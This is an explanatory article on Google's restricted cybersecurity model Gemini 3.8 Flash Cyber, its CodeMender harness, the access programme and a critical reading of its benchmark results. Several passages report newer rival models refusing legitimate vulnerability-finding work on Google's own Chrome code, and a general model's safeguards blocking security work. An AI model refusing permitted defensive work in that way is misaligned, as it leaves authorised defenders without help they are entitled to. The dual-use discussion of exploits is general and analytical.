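# Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber and Google's restricted release of a cybersecurity model

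## What Google released, and why such a model is restricted

Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber is an artificial intelligence model that Google tuned to find and repair flaws in software. Google released it on 2 September 2026 together with Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose language model that any developer or paying subscriber can use. Google gave the Cyber version only to organisations it had vetted. According to Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*, government authorities, critical infrastructure operators and software maintainers can apply through the Fairwind Program, an access scheme that Google opened the same day. The description of the model as "government-only" comes from headlines such as The Next Web's *Google releases Gemini 3.8 Flash and a cybersecurity variant limited to governments* (2026), though the article itself also mentions trusted testers. Flynn (2026),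 Google's vice president for security and privacy, wrote in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* that more than 650 partners were participating.

### Flaws, repairs and scores

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that someone can use to make it do something its owner did not intend. Many bugs are not vulnerabilities. A misplaced button, for example, may annoy users but does not help an attacker. An exploit is code or input that makes use of a vulnerability, and a patch is a change to the code that removes the flaw. Different programmers make the same kinds of mistake, so MITRE, an American non-profit, keeps a catalogue of them called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). Each entry describes a type of mistake and may cover thousands of vulnerabilities in different products.

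In a hypothetical example, a clinic runs a website where patients book appointments. When a patient logs in, the site issues a login token, a long random string that the browser sends with every later request so the patient doesn't have to retype the password. Logging out should cancel the token, but this site's logout button only deletes the browser's copy, and the server keeps accepting the token for another month. Anyone who has obtained a copy, for example from a shared computer, can still read the patient's appointments. The CWE catalogue lists this mistake as "insufficient session expiration".

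A tester looking for flaws in the clinic's site might read the code that handles logging out and the code that checks tokens, and notice that no step connects the two. This is only a suspicion, because another part of the program may clear out old tokens every few minutes, which would leave hardly any vulnerability to report. To find out, the tester sets up a private copy of the site with a made-up patient, logs in, logs out and sends the old token again. If the site returns the patient's appointments, the flaw is real, and the tester has used a small exploit to confirm it.

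The fix is to make the server cancel the token at logout. Writing that change may take minutes, but checking it takes longer, because the old token must now fail, a fresh login must still work, and the rest of the site must behave as before. A careful developer also looks for the same mistake elsewhere. If old tokens also keep working after a password change, fixing logout alone won't correct that. Patients are no safer until the clinic installs the new version on the live site.

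A language model on its own only produces text. To do the work at the clinic, it needs a harness, the software that gives a model tools, runs it repeatedly and checks its output. Here the harness would open the files, run the private copy of the site, return the results to the model and start another attempt if the first patch failed. Google's harness is CodeMender, its code security agent, and customers use the Flash Cyber models through it. Google launched the first of these models in July and wrote in *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber* that security work needs "careful orchestration of a model alongside an agent infrastructure". A good result may therefore depend as much on the harness as on the model, and the same model can do worse in a poorer harness.

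Developers compare such systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with set marking rules. Different stages of the clinic case call for different benchmarks. Google uses CyberGym, a Berkeley benchmark built on known vulnerabilities in real open-source projects, to measure how well AI agents find flaws. Collinear AI's CWE-Bench tests whether agents can repair them. Launch coverage, including *Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash is built for agents* (Plumb, 2026), reported Google's figure of 47.2% for Flash Cyber on CWE-Bench. This is a pass@1 score, the share of tasks solved on a single attempt.

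A model's score depends heavily on how many attempts it gets, so a score from five tries isn't directly comparable to a score from one. If a model solves a given task 40% of the time, the chance of at least one success in five tries is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, provided that the tries fail independently, which they often do not. Popa and Flynn (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber*, Google's fuller account of the July model, note that basic security models can get stuck in a loop and report the same issue repeatedly. A person or some part of the harness must also pick out the successful attempt from the failed ones.

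### Why the same skill serves both sides

Dual use means useful for both defence and attack. At the clinic, an attacker with access to the code would start as a defender would, by looking for the missing step and sending the old token to see what came back. The defender would then write a patch, while the attacker would look for patients' records. Google restricts its cyber models for this reason. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, acknowledges in *Fairwind Program* that the capabilities that let people find and fix critical vulnerabilities quickly could become "an equally powerful threat" in the wrong hands.

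On the whole, a better repair tool favours the people who own the software. An attacker has little use for a patch to the clinic's site, since the patch removes the flaw the attacker wanted to exploit. Publishing a patch may still help attackers, because anyone can compare the old version with the new one and learn roughly where the flaw was. Customers who have not yet installed the patch may then be worse off than before. Google states that it put fixing ahead of offensive capabilities such as exploitation when it developed Flash Cyber.

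That priority tilts the model towards defence but doesn't make it harmless. A tool that confirms flaws has to trigger them, and it can take little more work to turn that into a serious exploit. Popa and Flynn report that the July model found a vulnerability in a sensitive Google service and then produced a reliable working exploit for it. Google presents this as a success for its defenders, which it was, but it is also a clear example of dual use.

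A software flaw is dangerous from the time someone discovers it until the fixed version is in use, so speed matters. Raluca Ada Popa, who leads security for Gemini, has said that attackers need one significant flaw among millions of lines of code, while defenders must remove them all. i-SCOOP's *Gemini 3.8 Flash brings near frontier reasoning to a workhorse model* reports her remark and quotes Doug Turner, an engineering director for Google's Chrome browser, who spoke of a "vulnerability apocalypse" as generative AI drove up the number of reported flaws. If flaws become easy to find but stay slow to fix, known but unfixed flaws accumulate, so more reports make everyone less safe.

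Flynn argues that CodeMender with Flash Cyber closes this gap by producing verified patches in minutes, where manual work took weeks. The claim covers writing and checking a patch but not installing it, so a clinic that updates its site once a month would still wait up to a month. The gain is probably greatest for an organisation that runs its own software on its own servers and can install a patch the same day.

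The case for giving defenders access first rests on what Flynn calls an "adaptation window", in which they can use the new tool to find and repair vulnerabilities in their code before attackers obtain a similar one. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that a first search finds most of what a second would. Google's own results cast some doubt on this. Popa and Flynn found that the July model kept discovering new vulnerabilities as they ran it more times, so a patient attacker could still find some that the defender missed.

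The window also has to last long enough for the repairs to happen, and a head start can be brief. *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Google gave a small group of cyber defenders access to a later model, Gemini 4 Carbon, on 28 October. Thirteen days later, on 10 November, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced its opening to developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers. Early access still has a role for the security version, Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber, which Google plans to provide to Japanese government agencies, financial institutions and critical infrastructure operators, according to Telecompaper's *Google offers Japan early access to AI cyber defence tools*.

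Restricting the model also disadvantages some defenders. A small software project or local hospital not admitted to the scheme still has the same flaws, but a weaker tool for finding them. Flynn responds that any Google Cloud customer can run CodeMender with Google's publicly available models. That is a real alternative, but if Flash Cyber is as much better as Google maintains, the excluded organisations miss out on something valuable. Google believes the head start justifies this disadvantage, but no independent measurement supports that judgement, and Google is not neutral because it sells the product.

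### What a Flash model is, and what "Cyber" adds

Flash is Google's line of Gemini models that are smaller, faster and cheaper than its Pro models. Thurrott's *Google Releases Gemini 3.8 Flash and Cyber Variant* describes them as lightweight models for multi-step reasoning and for agents, which are programs that carry out a task over many steps. It also notes that Google had been releasing a new Flash model every three weeks since late July. Google built 3.8 Flash on 3.7 Flash, according to the model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026). Google bills for the general model by the token, a fragment of text, and charges $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens. The Next Web reported that both prices would double after the end of the year.

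Popa and Flynn argue that a small model suits hard security problems because the search is so large. A large program can run in an enormous number of different ways, and a flaw may appear in very few of them, so one expensive call to a very large model can become a bottleneck. CodeMender calls the smaller model many times, has it examine different paths through the code and gathers the findings into one report. At the general model's price, reading ten million tokens of code costs $7.50 once or $750 for a hundred readings, before any charge for output. Google's announcement lists no price for the Cyber variant.

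Developers can make a specialised variant of a general model by training it further on a narrower kind of work, which is called fine-tuning. Google made the July model by fine-tuning 3.5 Flash to find, validate and patch vulnerabilities. The difference in skill can be modest. In one July test on V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, the specialised model found 55 distinct confirmed issues and the general model found 47 in the same number of runs.

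Google says its two September models share a core, and SiliconANGLE's *Google launches two Gemini 3.8 models with cutting-edge reasoning capabilities* (2026) also reports a common technical foundation. Google adds that rigorous cybersecurity training helped drive the coding and reasoning gains across that core. The generally available model therefore also benefited from security training, and it differs from Flash Cyber partly in who is allowed to use it.

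Google says it restricts Flash Cyber to trusted defenders because the model has more permissive safeguards than the general 3.8 Flash. Safeguards, which Google also calls mitigations, are the training and filters that make a model refuse or block harmful requests. Those in the general model cover offensive cyber work, among other dangers. Markovic (2026) gives the same reason for the restriction in *Google’s Gemini 3.8 Flash takes on bigger AI models*.

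Looser safeguards are useful because a request to examine code for flaws can look much the same whether it comes from the clinic's developer or from a thief, so a model that refuses the thief may well refuse the developer too. When Popa and Flynn compared models on finding vulnerabilities in new Chrome code, they left out competitors' versions more recent than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because the safeguards in those versions made them refuse the task, even though Google's own staff were checking Google's own browser. Google avoids this problem by loosening the model's refusals and vetting the customers who use it. This approach depends heavily on how well Google chooses its partners and how closely it watches them.

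### Timeline, July to November 2026

- 21 July: Google announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber for governments and trusted partners, in the same launch as the general-purpose Gemini 3.6 Flash.
- Mid-August: Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash, three weeks before its successor.
- 2 September: Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash generally and Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber to vetted organisations, and opened the Fairwind Program.
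- 13 October: Google released Gemini 4 Argon, a general-purpose model, on the date given by Cornelißen (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*.
- 28 October: Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon and gave selected cyber defenders the first access.
- 10 November: Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon to developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers.

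## The earlier variant: Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, July 2026

Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber had one direct predecessor, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, which Google fine-tuned from 3.5 Flash. Google announced the earlier model on 21 July 2026, six weeks before the September release. Popa and Flynn wrote that governments and trusted partners would get the 3.5 model "soon", only through CodeMender, in a limited pilot that Google intended to expand over time.

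Google did not specify most of the pilot's terms. *Now in preview* (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, 2026), an announcement from Google's cloud business, described the participants only as "a small set". Two days later, TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted that Google had published no price, selection criteria or date for a general release. Organisations that wanted to join could not tell whether they qualified. The Fairwind Program, which followed the pilot in September, at least gave them somewhere to apply.

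Google wanted the pilot to give defenders a head start. TechRepublic cites an estimate by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, that the first attack on a flaw comes an average of seven days before the patch is released. Faster patching limits the damage in such cases but comes too late to prevent it, so defenders need to find the flaw before attackers do. It is unclear whether CodeMender helps them do this. According to TechRepublic, Google had not shown that it shortened the time between the first attack and the patch in other companies' live systems.

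### Earlier security models, and the gap between 3.5 and 3.8

The July model appears to be the first Flash Cyber. When Google compared its September model with earlier security models, 3.5 Flash Cyber was the only one it named.

Google had an older security model of a different kind. *Google announces Sec-Gemini v1, a new experimental cybersecurity model* (Burzstein and Tishchenko, 2025) described a system that combined Gemini with constantly updated data on threats and known vulnerabilities. It helped analysts work out what had caused an incident, which group was behind an attack and how much a given vulnerability mattered. Its reported scores came from multiple-choice questions about threats and a test of classifying vulnerabilities by underlying cause, using the CWE catalogue. Burzstein and Tishchenko did not list finding new flaws in code or repairing them among its uses. Google offered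 Sec-Gemini free to selected organisations for research, so it was already choosing who could use a security model by April 2025.

The general models between the two Flash Cyber releases seem to have had no security variant. Google launched 3.6 Flash on the same day as 3.5 Flash Cyber, so the security model was already one version behind the general line when it appeared. Google gave no reason for the lag, which may simply reflect the time needed for specialised training and testing. In August, Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.7 Flash* presented the next general model without a Cyber version. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), lists six channels through which customers can access the model, and CodeMender is not one of them. Google may have trained security versions of 3.6 or 3.7 for its own staff without announcing them.

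### CodeMender since October 2025

CodeMender predates the models it now runs on. Popa and Flynn (2025) presented it in *Introducing CodeMender* on 6 October 2025, after six months of development. At the time, it ran on Gemini Deep Think, Google's models for long reasoning, and had already contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, some as large as 4.5 million lines of code.

The agent starts by looking for the cause of a flaw, which may be far from the place where the program crashes. It can pause a running program to inspect it, search the code, and use fuzzing, which feeds the program large numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks. In one case from the October announcement, the crash report showed a memory error, but the cause was a mistake in how the program kept track of a file's elements while reading it. The patch changed only a few lines.

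CodeMender then drafts a patch and checks it. One reviewing agent, built on a language model, compares the old and new code to find regressions, things that used to work and no longer do. CodeMender can also use a language model to judge whether a rewritten function still does the same job. If a check fails, CodeMender revises the patch and tries again. A model reviewing a patch may miss the same mistake that a similar model made when writing it. CodeMender also uses tests that run the program, which are less prone to this problem.

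In October 2025, Google's researchers reviewed every CodeMender patch and decided whether to send it to the project concerned, so the figure of 72 reflects the work of both CodeMender and its reviewers. Popa and Flynn did not report how many patches the reviewers rejected or how many the projects declined. The figure therefore shows that CodeMender can produce acceptable repairs, but not how often it does so.

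Besides patching known flaws, CodeMender can protect code against flaws that nobody has found yet. Google applied it to parts of libwebp, a widely used image library, where it added annotations that make the compiled program check its memory accesses. Attackers had earlier used a flaw in libwebp against iPhones. Popa and Flynn say the annotations would have made that flaw harmless, along with most similar flaws in the annotated code.

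By July 2026 the research project had become a product. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel describe a preview version that scans a customer's code, confirms each suspected flaw in an isolated environment the customer controls, and then writes and tests a patch. The customer's developers must approve the patch before it enters the code, a final check that Google's security researchers used to make. The developers know their own software better but may have far less time for each patch.

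This preview was separate from the Flash Cyber pilot and ran on Gemini models that anyone could already use. But TechRepublic reported that Google admitted only selected enterprise customers and allowed them to use the preview only for testing, not for commercial or production work. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel promised "zero retention of source code data", but according to TechRepublic, the service sends selected snippets to Google's cloud and can keep session data for up to seven days unless the customer deletes it sooner. Perhaps Google does not count session data as source code, but a security agency would want Google to clarify this before scanning anything sensitive.

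### Many cheap runs against one expensive run

Popa and Flynn's argument that many cheap runs of a small model beat one expensive run of a large model depends on prices and success rates. Suppose a large model detects a particular flaw in 30% of its runs, a small model detects it in only 10%, and a small run costs a fifth as much. For the price of one large run, the customer gets five small ones. If these succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one detects the flaw is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, so the small model is the better purchase. If a small run cost half as much as a large one, the customer could afford only two, and the chance would fall to 19%.

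The argument fails for any flaw that the small model cannot recognise at all, because more runs will not help. It is also weaker when the runs are similar, since five searches of the same path find little more than one. Popa and Flynn therefore stress the number of distinct flaws that a model finds, and their argument depends on the July model continuing to find new ones with more runs, as they say it did.

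More runs also produce more false alarms and duplicates. If each run raised two false alarms, five runs could leave a developer with ten to rule out. The method's value therefore depends heavily on how well CodeMender validates and merges the findings. TechRepublic noted that Google had published no false-positive rate, so outsiders cannot judge how well it does this.

The cost saving is also hard to check. Google said that 3.5 Flash Cyber costs less per token than larger models, but a model that needs more tokens for the same job can still cost more overall. The Decoder's *Google ships three new Gemini Flash models* reproduced Google's figures for DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks. 3.5 Flash, the model Flash Cyber is based on, averaged 276,000 output tokens per task, compared with 97,000 for 3.6 Flash. It's unclear whether the security training changed how many tokens the model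 uses.

Google also had a commercial reason to praise small models that July. Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (2026) noted that the launch did not include Gemini 3.5 Pro, a more powerful model that was reportedly months behind schedule. The argument for small models is still persuasive for some jobs, especially scanning every change programmers make to a large product, where a costly model would soon become unaffordable. But Google had no new large model of its own to compare with the small one, so the July results can't show whether a larger Gemini with the same security training would have been worth its price.

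### The four July tests

Popa and Flynn reported four tests, of which CyberGym gave the widest comparison with rivals. According to The Decoder, Flash Cyber scored 83.2% inside CodeMender, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6%. The five systems compared scored between 83.1% and 85.6%, so Google's was 0.1 percentage points above the lowest.

CodeMender could call the model up to five times on each CyberGym task before delivering a final report. Popa and Flynn labelled the result pass@1, which is defensible for the whole system, since it submitted one report per task, but misleading for the model, which may have had five attempts. The model's success rate on a single call could be as high as the published 83%, if the extra calls added nothing. It could be as low as 30%, if all tasks were equally hard, the calls failed independently and CodeMender always recognised a correct answer. The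 true figure is probably well above 30%, since tasks differ in difficulty and repeated calls tend to fail on the same ones.

The rivals' scores came from the companies that made those models, each presumably using its own harness and its own limits on time and cost. Google's five calls per task give Flash Cyber an advantage over a rival that made only one, but perhaps not over a rival that, like Google, used an elaborate harness. A fair comparison would run all the models in the same harness with the same limits, and Google did not report one for CyberGym. Its result is better evidence of how the product performs than of how the models compare, because a partner in the pilot would also use the model through CodeMender.

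The differences between the five systems are small. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, chance alone would typically shift a score of 83% by about 1.7 points in either direction, and on 1,500 tasks by about one point. Benchmarks can also hide real differences when scores are near the maximum. Epoch AI, a research group, made this point about many of the tests that people first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Scores were close to the maximum, although Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. CyberGym may have had a similar problem by July, though a score of 83% still leaves some room for improvement.

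Some CyberGym tasks could have closely resembled the model's training material. Popa and Flynn say that Google's database of more than 700,000 open-source vulnerabilities, and over ten years of results from the company's fuzzing service, helped them choose good training examples. CyberGym also consists of known open-source vulnerabilities, and Popa and Flynn do not explain how they kept its tasks separate from the training material.

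For the second test, Google's Big Sleep team, which uses AI to search for unknown vulnerabilities, built its own evaluation from critical and hard-to-find flaws in complex software such as the Chrome and Safari browsers. Popa and Flynn write that 3.5 Flash Cyber did significantly better than 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash. The comparison with 3.6 Flash matters more because that was the newer general model, and beating it suggests that the security training helped more than one ordinary update did. Popa and Flynn call the evaluation independent, but the Big Sleep team also works for Google. The team ran the evaluation without safety guardrails, so a partner's version might refuse some of the same work.

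The third test was the best protected against models having seen the answers in training. Chrome's developers scan commits, the individual changes programmers make to the code, for new vulnerabilities. Google ran the models through this process on flaws it had not disclosed publicly, so no model could have learned the answers from published reports. Flash Cyber again did significantly better than 3.5 Flash.

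The comparison with outside models is much weaker here, because the newer rivals refused the task and Google left them out. Excluding them was reasonable, since a refusal is not evidence of skill or the lack of it, but it meant comparing Flash Cyber, which has looser restrictions, with an older general-purpose model, Claude Opus 4.6. Another specialised security model, such as GPT-5.5-Cyber, would have been a better comparison, but Popa and Flynn do not report running it on Chrome's code. Their results support the claim that Flash Cyber was useful where newer public models refused the task, but not that it was more capable than those models.

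In the last and most concrete test, on Chrome's V8 engine, Flash Cyber found 55 distinct confirmed flaws, the general 3.5 Flash found 47, and Claude Opus 4.6 found 36. Security training thus raised the count by about 17% over the model Google had started from. All three models had the same number of runs, which is a fair basis for comparing skill. A comparison at equal cost might have favoured the two Flash models even more if Opus costs more to run.

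Ten of the 55 flaws were missed by both other models, so at least one of them found the remaining 45. Since 3.5 Flash found 47, it must have caught at least two that Flash Cyber missed. A defender with access to both would therefore benefit from running both, and an organisation outside the pilot could have found many of the same flaws with the public model. Popa and Flynn reported only totals, with no breakdown by severity, so it is unclear how dangerous the ten extra flaws were.

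Outside these tests, Google was already using 3.5 Flash Cyber on the code of Chrome, Android, Cloud, Ads and YouTube, and this internal use produced the working exploit that Google reported. Testers at Wiz, a cloud security company that Google owns, also saw a clear improvement over 3.5 Flash. All of this evidence comes from within Google. TechRepublic found no independent testing in production, and no data on how often developers accepted the model's patches or the patches broke something else.

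The most important omission from the July results is data on patches. Google introduced 3.5 Flash Cyber as a model that finds, validates and repairs vulnerabilities, but all four tests measured how well it finds them. The 72 repairs from October 2025 don't show how well it repairs them, because CodeMender made those repairs with different models. Google gave no benchmark score for repair until it released the September model.

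## Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber: its purpose and reported performance

Google built Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber to find vulnerabilities in large codebases and write patches for them, which CodeMender then verifies. Google's July announcement was mostly about finding vulnerabilities, but in September the company shifted its emphasis to repairing them. Google says it prioritized repair over exploitation during development. Flynn argues that finding weaknesses only "creates awareness and fear" and that security comes from fixing them.

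Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), a post by the Chrome security team, describes what this work involves in a very large program. As in CodeMender, one agent drafts fixes and another reviews them. Other agents write tests, which can save developers weeks of work, and a developer reviews the result. The team published the post on 30 July, a month before 3.8 Flash Cyber came out, so the new model joined a process that already worked. When the post appeared, Chrome versions 149 and 150 had fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined.

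Large projects have millions of lines of code, too many for the model to read at once, so the harness has to choose what the model sees. The general 3.8 Flash can take in up to a million tokens at once, or very roughly 100,000 lines of code, and Google has given no separate limit for the Cyber version.

Besides repair, Google DeepMind allows partners to use its cyber models for malware analysis, reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and authorised threat simulation. Google's emphasis on repair therefore describes how it developed the model more than how customers may use it.

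### The shared core, and what Google has not disclosed

Google claims that security training improved the coding and reasoning of the core shared by its two September models. This is plausible because ordinary programming also requires tracing flaws through many files and testing suspicions against a running program.

The published scores neither confirm nor refute the claim. In *Gemini 3.8 Flash & 3.8 Flash Cyber Benchmarks Explained*, Zeeb (2026) says the largest gains over 3.7 Flash came in adversarial, multi-step work, and thinks this pattern fits the claim. The score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, rose from 65.3% to 73.7%. But Zeeb's figures, transcribed from Google's charts, also include a larger jump, from 43.5% to 56.5%, on a set of hard bioinformatics problems, which have no obvious link to security. To test the claim, Google would have to train the same model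 without the security material and compare the two. It has published no such comparison, and it names the training as only one of several innovations behind the gains.

Google has not said how large Flash Cyber is, what data it was trained on or what access costs. Google DeepMind's model card covers only the general 3.8 Flash, and it refers readers to the 3.7 Flash card for architecture and training data. The best clue to the security training is from July, when Popa and Flynn wrote that Google's models learn to use professional security tools and to read through millions of lines of code in projects such as Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome. Google was probably still using this material six weeks later.

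Google repeatedly compares Flash Cyber with "larger" models but doesn't give its size, so readers can't tell whether it is half the size of its rivals or a twentieth. Google also doesn't give the price, which would be a more useful measure for customers.

### CyberGym: what the test asks

Google's main evidence that the model can find flaws is its score on CyberGym, a benchmark that Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) built from 1,507 real vulnerabilities in 188 open-source projects. These vulnerabilities all came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service.

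In the main version of the test, the agent receives the unpatched code, a working copy of the program and a written description of the flaw. The description typically gives the type of flaw, its cause and roughly where it is. The agent must produce an input that triggers the flaw. It can try an input, see how the program responds and revise the input.

Wang and colleagues score each attempt automatically by running the agent's input on the program before and after the historical patch, with sanitizers switched on. Sanitizers are checks added at compile time that stop the program and report an error if it misuses memory. The input must trigger a sanitizer in the unpatched version but not in the patched one. An input that crashes both versions has probably hit some other flaw and gets no credit.

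Wang and colleagues cite research in which human experts needed about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report. Automating this is useful because a report that comes with a working test is much quicker to confirm.

In CyberGym's main task, the agent has to demonstrate a flaw that has already been described to it, which is not quite what most people would understand by "finding vulnerabilities". In the clinic example, the tester had to notice that logging out never cancelled the token, but the equivalent CyberGym task would start with a note describing that flaw. The benchmark also has a harder setting, Level 0, in which the agent gets the code with no description and may look for any flaw. Google doesn't say in its announcement which level it used, but it refers to "autonomous vulnerability discovery", which fits Level 0 better than the main task.

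The rivals' scores suggest that Google ran the main task. A reference page on Anthropic's results, also titled *CyberGym*, calls the test "targeted vulnerability reproduction" and says the model works from a high-level description. Google's comparison with Anthropic's models would make little sense if Google had run a different test, so Google very probably used descriptions too. "Reproducing known vulnerabilities" would then be the more accurate label.

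The looser label is partly justified, because an agent given the approximate location of a vulnerability must still search a codebase that may have thousands of files. Reproducing known vulnerabilities and finding new ones also seem to be related skills. Wang and colleagues' agents found 34 previously unknown vulnerabilities, some by accident while trying to reproduce old ones and most in an open-ended search of 431 projects. A high CyberGym score is therefore a reason to expect some ability to find new vulnerabilities, though it doesn't measure how much.

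The test also doesn't quite match Google's emphasis on repair, because a model earns credit for an input that makes a program fail but none for a patch.

### CyberGym: the scores

The table shows the discovery scores Google published in September, as Zeeb transcribed them. GPT-5.6 Sol is a general model from OpenAI, and Claude Mythos 5 is from Anthropic.

| Model | CyberGym | Google's 20-language test |
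|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | 86.2% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 85.6% | not given |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | not given |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | 77.5% | 46.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | not given | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | not given | not given |

Flash Cyber leads GPT-5.5-Cyber by 0.6 percentage points. If both companies ran the full set, that is nine tasks out of 1,507, a gap that chance could easily explain. Its lead over Mythos 5 is larger, at about 36 tasks, but a difference in harness could still explain it. The 85.6% is OpenAI's own figure, reported in Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*.

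Wiz's *Cyber Model Arena*, a public leaderboard that tests models in several harnesses, shows how much a harness can matter. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 36.8% overall in OpenCode and 26.2% in Google's Gemini CLI. That ten-point gap for a single model is much larger than any difference among the top four on CyberGym. The CyberGym scores support the claim that Flash Cyber performs about as well as the best rival systems, but not Google's stronger claim that it "surpasses" much larger models.

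In July Google reported a score of 83.2% for the predecessor, 3.5 Flash Cyber, but its September chart shows 77.5% for the same model. The most likely explanation is a difference in the number of calls. For the July figure, CodeMender could call the model up to five times per task, while the September figure may come from a single call. Google's announcement doesn't mention the change.

If that explanation is right, repeated runs helped little on CyberGym. If all tasks were equally hard and the calls were independent, a model that succeeds 77.5% of the time would solve 1 − 0.225⁵, or more than 99.9%, within five calls. The actual gain was under six points, so the model evidently kept failing on the same tasks. Repeated runs may well help more in open-ended searches, where each run can explore a different part of the code.

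The number of calls allowed per task also affects how much progress Google can claim. If Google gave 3.8 Flash Cyber one call per task, its score should be compared with 77.5%, a gain of 8.7 points that reduces the share of failed tasks by more than a third. If Google allowed five calls, the right comparison is with the 83.2% it advertised in July, and the gain is three points.

Google's training material may have overlapped with CyberGym's tasks, since both drew on OSS-Fuzz and the dates don't rule it out. CyberGym's newest vulnerability became public in April 2025, and about nine in ten of its tasks come from a collection that ends in July 2024. The general 3.8 Flash has a knowledge cutoff of March 2026, or January 2025 in some fields. Rivals could have trained on the same public records, so the possible overlap casts more doubt on the absolute scores than on the ranking.

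Scores on CyberGym have risen very quickly. The best result that Wang and colleagues reported was 22.0%, for GPT-5 with extended reasoning. Tech Jack Solutions warns against comparing that with the companies' later figures, because the paper's number comes from a subset of 300 tasks and the companies used the full set. Anthropic's own results are comparable with each other, and they rose from 51% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 83.1% for Claude Mythos Preview. Four systems now score between 83% and 87%, so the benchmark does little to distinguish them. By late November, Google DeepMind's page for its Gemini 4 models no longer listed CyberGym among the security tests.

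### The internal test in 20 languages

CyberGym covers only memory errors, mainly in programs written in C and C++, older languages in which a programmer's mistake can let a program read or overwrite memory it shouldn't touch. Such errors are common and dangerous, but the clinic's logout flaw isn't one of them. Most websites and business software are written in other languages and have other kinds of flaws.

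Google therefore built an internal benchmark in which the model must find many kinds of vulnerability in complex codebases across 20 programming languages. Flash Cyber succeeded on 71% of the tasks. *Gemini 3.8 Flash is out with a new focus on cybersecurity* (Oberoi, 2026) reported the same figure, along with 58.9% for 3.7 Flash and 46.6% for 3.5 Flash Cyber.

This test appears closer to a customer's needs than CyberGym, and the improvement over the July model is much larger, at 24 points. The result is also much harder to check, because Google has not published the tasks, their number or the languages, or explained what counts as a success. A model that names the right file but misunderstands the flaw might pass or fail depending on the marking scheme. Google gave no scores for other companies' models, so the 71% doesn't show how the model compares with rivals.

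Of the two older models in these results, the general 3.7 Flash beat the specialised 3.5 Flash Cyber by more than 12 points. Security training had helped in July, when 3.5 Flash Cyber did better than the general models of the day on Google's own tests. Within weeks, the general line had apparently improved enough to overtake it on this broader range of flaws. A specialised model may therefore become outdated fairly quickly unless its maker keeps rebuilding it on the latest core.

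The table has an empty row because Google gave no score on either test for the general 3.8 Flash. Comparing the Cyber version with that model would show what the Cyber version adds. Some of the 12-point gain from 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash Cyber must come from the newer core, which itself benefited from security training, so the Cyber version might account for most of the gain or very little of it. An organisation that could use the public model today would want this comparison more than any other when deciding whether to apply for restricted access.

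The omission may have an innocent explanation. The general model's safeguards block some security work, so an ordinary test would partly measure refusals. But Google had run its July models without guardrails for one internal evaluation and could presumably have done the same here.

### Reports from Chrome, Wiz and Google Cloud

Google also reported results from three teams that had used the model on real systems or on their own tests. All three belong to Google, which bought Wiz earlier in 2026 for $32 billion, as Plumb noted.

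The Chrome security team found that Flash Cyber produced 2.6 times as many correct patches for Chrome vulnerabilities as "the best commercial models". This is the most relevant of the three claims because it concerns repair. Google didn't name the other models or say how many vulnerabilities the team used, so the ratio could mean 26 patches against 10 or 260 against 100. It also didn't explain who judged whether a patch was correct, which matters because passing automatic tests is a lower standard than being accepted and shipped by a Chrome developer.

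Refusals could explain some of the gap. In July, Google left newer rivals out of a Chrome comparison because they refused to look for flaws. Suppose two equally skilled models each correctly patch 60% of the flaws they work on, but one refuses 62 out of 100 tasks. It would produce about 23 correct patches against the other's 60, a ratio of 2.6 with no difference in skill. Models probably refuse to patch flaws less often than they refuse to find them, so refusals are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Google should still say how it counted refusals.

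Flash Cyber beat the leading models by a factor of 2.6 on Google's own code, and familiarity with that code may also account for a good part of the margin. Google's models train on large projects like Chromium, and its engineers have tuned their tools to this code for years. On CWE-Bench, an outside test of patching other people's code, Flash Cyber scored slightly below the leading model. This familiarity is no drawback for Chrome's users, but the outside test is a better guide for a bank or a power company.

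Wiz tested the model on an internal benchmark of penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Google reports "+7.5-9.7% higher recall" than other leading models at a cost 2.3 to 5.2 times lower. Recall is the share of the real flaws that a tool finds. Google doesn't make clear whether the gain is in percentage points, as Zeeb assumes, or relative to the rival's score. If a rival found 60% of the flaws, a 7.5% gain would put Flash Cyber at 67.5% on the first reading and 64.5% on the second.

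Recall also doesn't account for false alarms. A tool that flagged every line of a program would have perfect recall but be useless. The Chrome team has estimated that assessing one security report by hand takes between 5 and 30 minutes or more, so a hundred false alarms would take at least 8 hours and could easily take 50. Google gave no false-alarm rate for the Wiz benchmark or for any of its other September results.

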